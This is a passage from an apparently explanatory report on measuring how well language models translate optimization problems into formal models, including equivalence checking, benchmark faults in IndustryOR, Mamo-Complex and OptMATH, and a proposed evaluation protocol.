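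The generated model can permit the same solutions as the reference model, permit additional ones, exclude some, or both add and exclude solutions. An omitted constraint on its own normally adds solutions, and an unwanted constraint on its own normally excludes some.

The program supports its results with evidence that a separate checker can verify. To show that a linear model enforces a constraint, the program looks for a combination of the model's constraints that implies it. In the third workshop translation, adding $d + s \leq 40$ and $-d \leq 0$ gives $s \leq 40$, which proves that the extra constraint is harmless. To show that a constraint is missing, the program produces a solution that only one of the models permits, such as −1 desks and no shelves. If it finds neither kind of evidence, it reports "unknown".

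Zhu and Xu tested three language models on 173 problems, each in two versions, which makes 346 attempts per model.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a readable model | 334 | 156 | 196 |
| Program paired the variables | 277 | 130 | 164 |
| Ran, but provably differed from the reference | 49 | 35 | 25 |
| Permitted the same solutions, but failed a structural match | 25 | 8 | 18 |

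The third row gives minimum counts, because some of the undecided models may also be wrong. It includes differences of every kind, not just missing constraints. The first row is a poor measure of modelling skill, because the code had to export its model in a particular format on the first attempt, and 17 of Qwen's failures were provider errors. The last row shows how often a comparison of structure alone would have rejected a model with the right set of solutions.

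Equivalence testing works whether or not a condition binds, so it would detect the workshop's missing non-negativity condition at both 100 and 150 hours. It still needs a correct reference, and Zhu and Xu's program supports only linear models whose whole-number variables have limited ranges.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Except for checking that the output runs, all these measures depend on the reference, and many references are wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that about half of the problems in two widely used collections, and 41% of those in a third, needed correction or clarification. The table leaves out some rarer faults, and a problem can have more than one.

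| Fault | IndustryOR | Mamo-Complex | OptMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 0% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Ambiguous wording | 11% | 1.4% | 7% |
| Wrong reference answer | 25% | 19.9% | 6% |
| Unclear whether fractions are allowed | 4% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Any fault | 50% | 51% | 41% |

Some of the errors in the reference answers are easy to confirm. One problem is to find the cheapest way to move medical supplies between cities, and its reference cost is 6. Sending two units from city 6 to city 3 at a cost of 1 each, and one unit from city 2 to city 0 at a cost of 2, meets every demand at a total cost of 4. Another problem has no feasible solution, so no correct model could return its reference value of 472.3.

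University staff and doctoral students in operations research reviewed each collection four times over a month. They filled in missing data in much the same way as for the training problems. They also corrected wrong answers, changed the data of infeasible problems and rewrote ambiguous requests, such as one that asked for both the lowest cost and the widest coverage. They published a log of the corrections for IndustryOR and OptMATH, with the reason for each.

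After this cleaning, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 40–60% to 70–90% with the same solving method, so a large part of its apparent failure rate had come from the tests.

Teams correct the same collection differently. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on four corrected versions of IndustryOR, and it scored 82.7% on their own version and 69.7%, 68.3% and 66.7% on the other three. They report five remaining faults in one of the other three. The spread of 16 percentage points is larger than many of the improvements that papers in this field report, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same version.

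### How an unstated whole number makes an answer disputable

One of the problems that Zhang and colleagues corrected involves a company that makes products A and B. A unit of A earns £30 and takes 6 hours, a unit of B earns £10 and takes 3 hours, and the company has 40 hours a week. It must make at least three times as many units of B as of A. A unit of A needs four times as much storage space as a unit of B, and the company can store no more than four units of A each week.

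The request doesn't specify whether the company can make part of a unit. The storage rule is also ambiguous, because it could mean that both products share a space the size of four units of A, or that only A has a limit. The two questions lead to four different answers:

| | Fractions allowed | Whole units only |
|---|---|---|
| A and B share the space | £146.67 | £140 |
| Only A has a limit | £160 | £150 |

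The reference answer was corrected from 146.667 to 160. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a correction about whole numbers, but both answers allow fractional units. A profit of £160 requires 2⅔ units of A and 8 of B. The change comes from the other reading of the storage rule. If A and B are indivisible products, a translator that adds the whole-number condition gets 140 or 150 and is marked wrong against either reference.

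When a problem doesn't state whether fractions are allowed, Zhang and colleagues either add a sentence specifying this or accept more than one answer. The added sentence makes the score fairer, but the problem then no longer tests whether a translator can supply the condition itself. If several answers are accepted, a translator can get full marks without reporting which reading it chose.

### Which figures isolate implicit constraints

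Few published figures concern implicit constraints alone. The figure for DeepSeek Math's omissions of non-negativity does, but it comes from one problem and a small model. The selectivity scores cover both missed and needless conditions, but only in everyday questions. The 20.4% figure for Mamo-Complex concerns only a question about whole numbers, but it counts faults in the benchmark, not a translator's errors.

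The other figures combine errors on implicit constraints with other errors, so none of them gives the rate at which a current model leaves an implicit constraint out of a formal model. The OptiMUS percentages, Zhu and Xu's counts and every accuracy based on optimal values have this problem. So do counts of faults hidden behind a matching value, because Li and colleagues include reversed objectives as well as omitted constraints. A translator's accuracy can rise because it makes fewer coding errors, even if it omits unstated conditions as often as before.

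### A short evaluation protocol

A test designed to measure that rate could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the conditions to test, such as non-negativity, whole numbers and balance. For each, write pairs of requests that differ as little as possible, one where the condition applies and one where it doesn't. Desks and paint would be a pair for whole numbers.
2. Have two experts write the reference models independently. If they disagree about a condition, use that request to test whether the translator asks or reports its assumption, and leave it out of the error rate.
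3. Choose figures for which adding or removing the condition changes the optimal value. Include several data sets per request, from quiet and busy periods.
4. Run the code in a tool that leaves variables free by default, or inspect every bound and type, so that the tool's defaults can't hide an omission.
5. Compare the permitted solutions as well as the values. Look for a solution that the translation permits and the reference forbids, and then for the reverse.
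6. Report separately how often the translator omitted a condition that applied, added one that didn't, miswrote one, or produced code that didn't run. Count undecided comparisons as undecided.
7. State the number of requests and the uncertainty. With 100 independent requests and an observed omission rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way.
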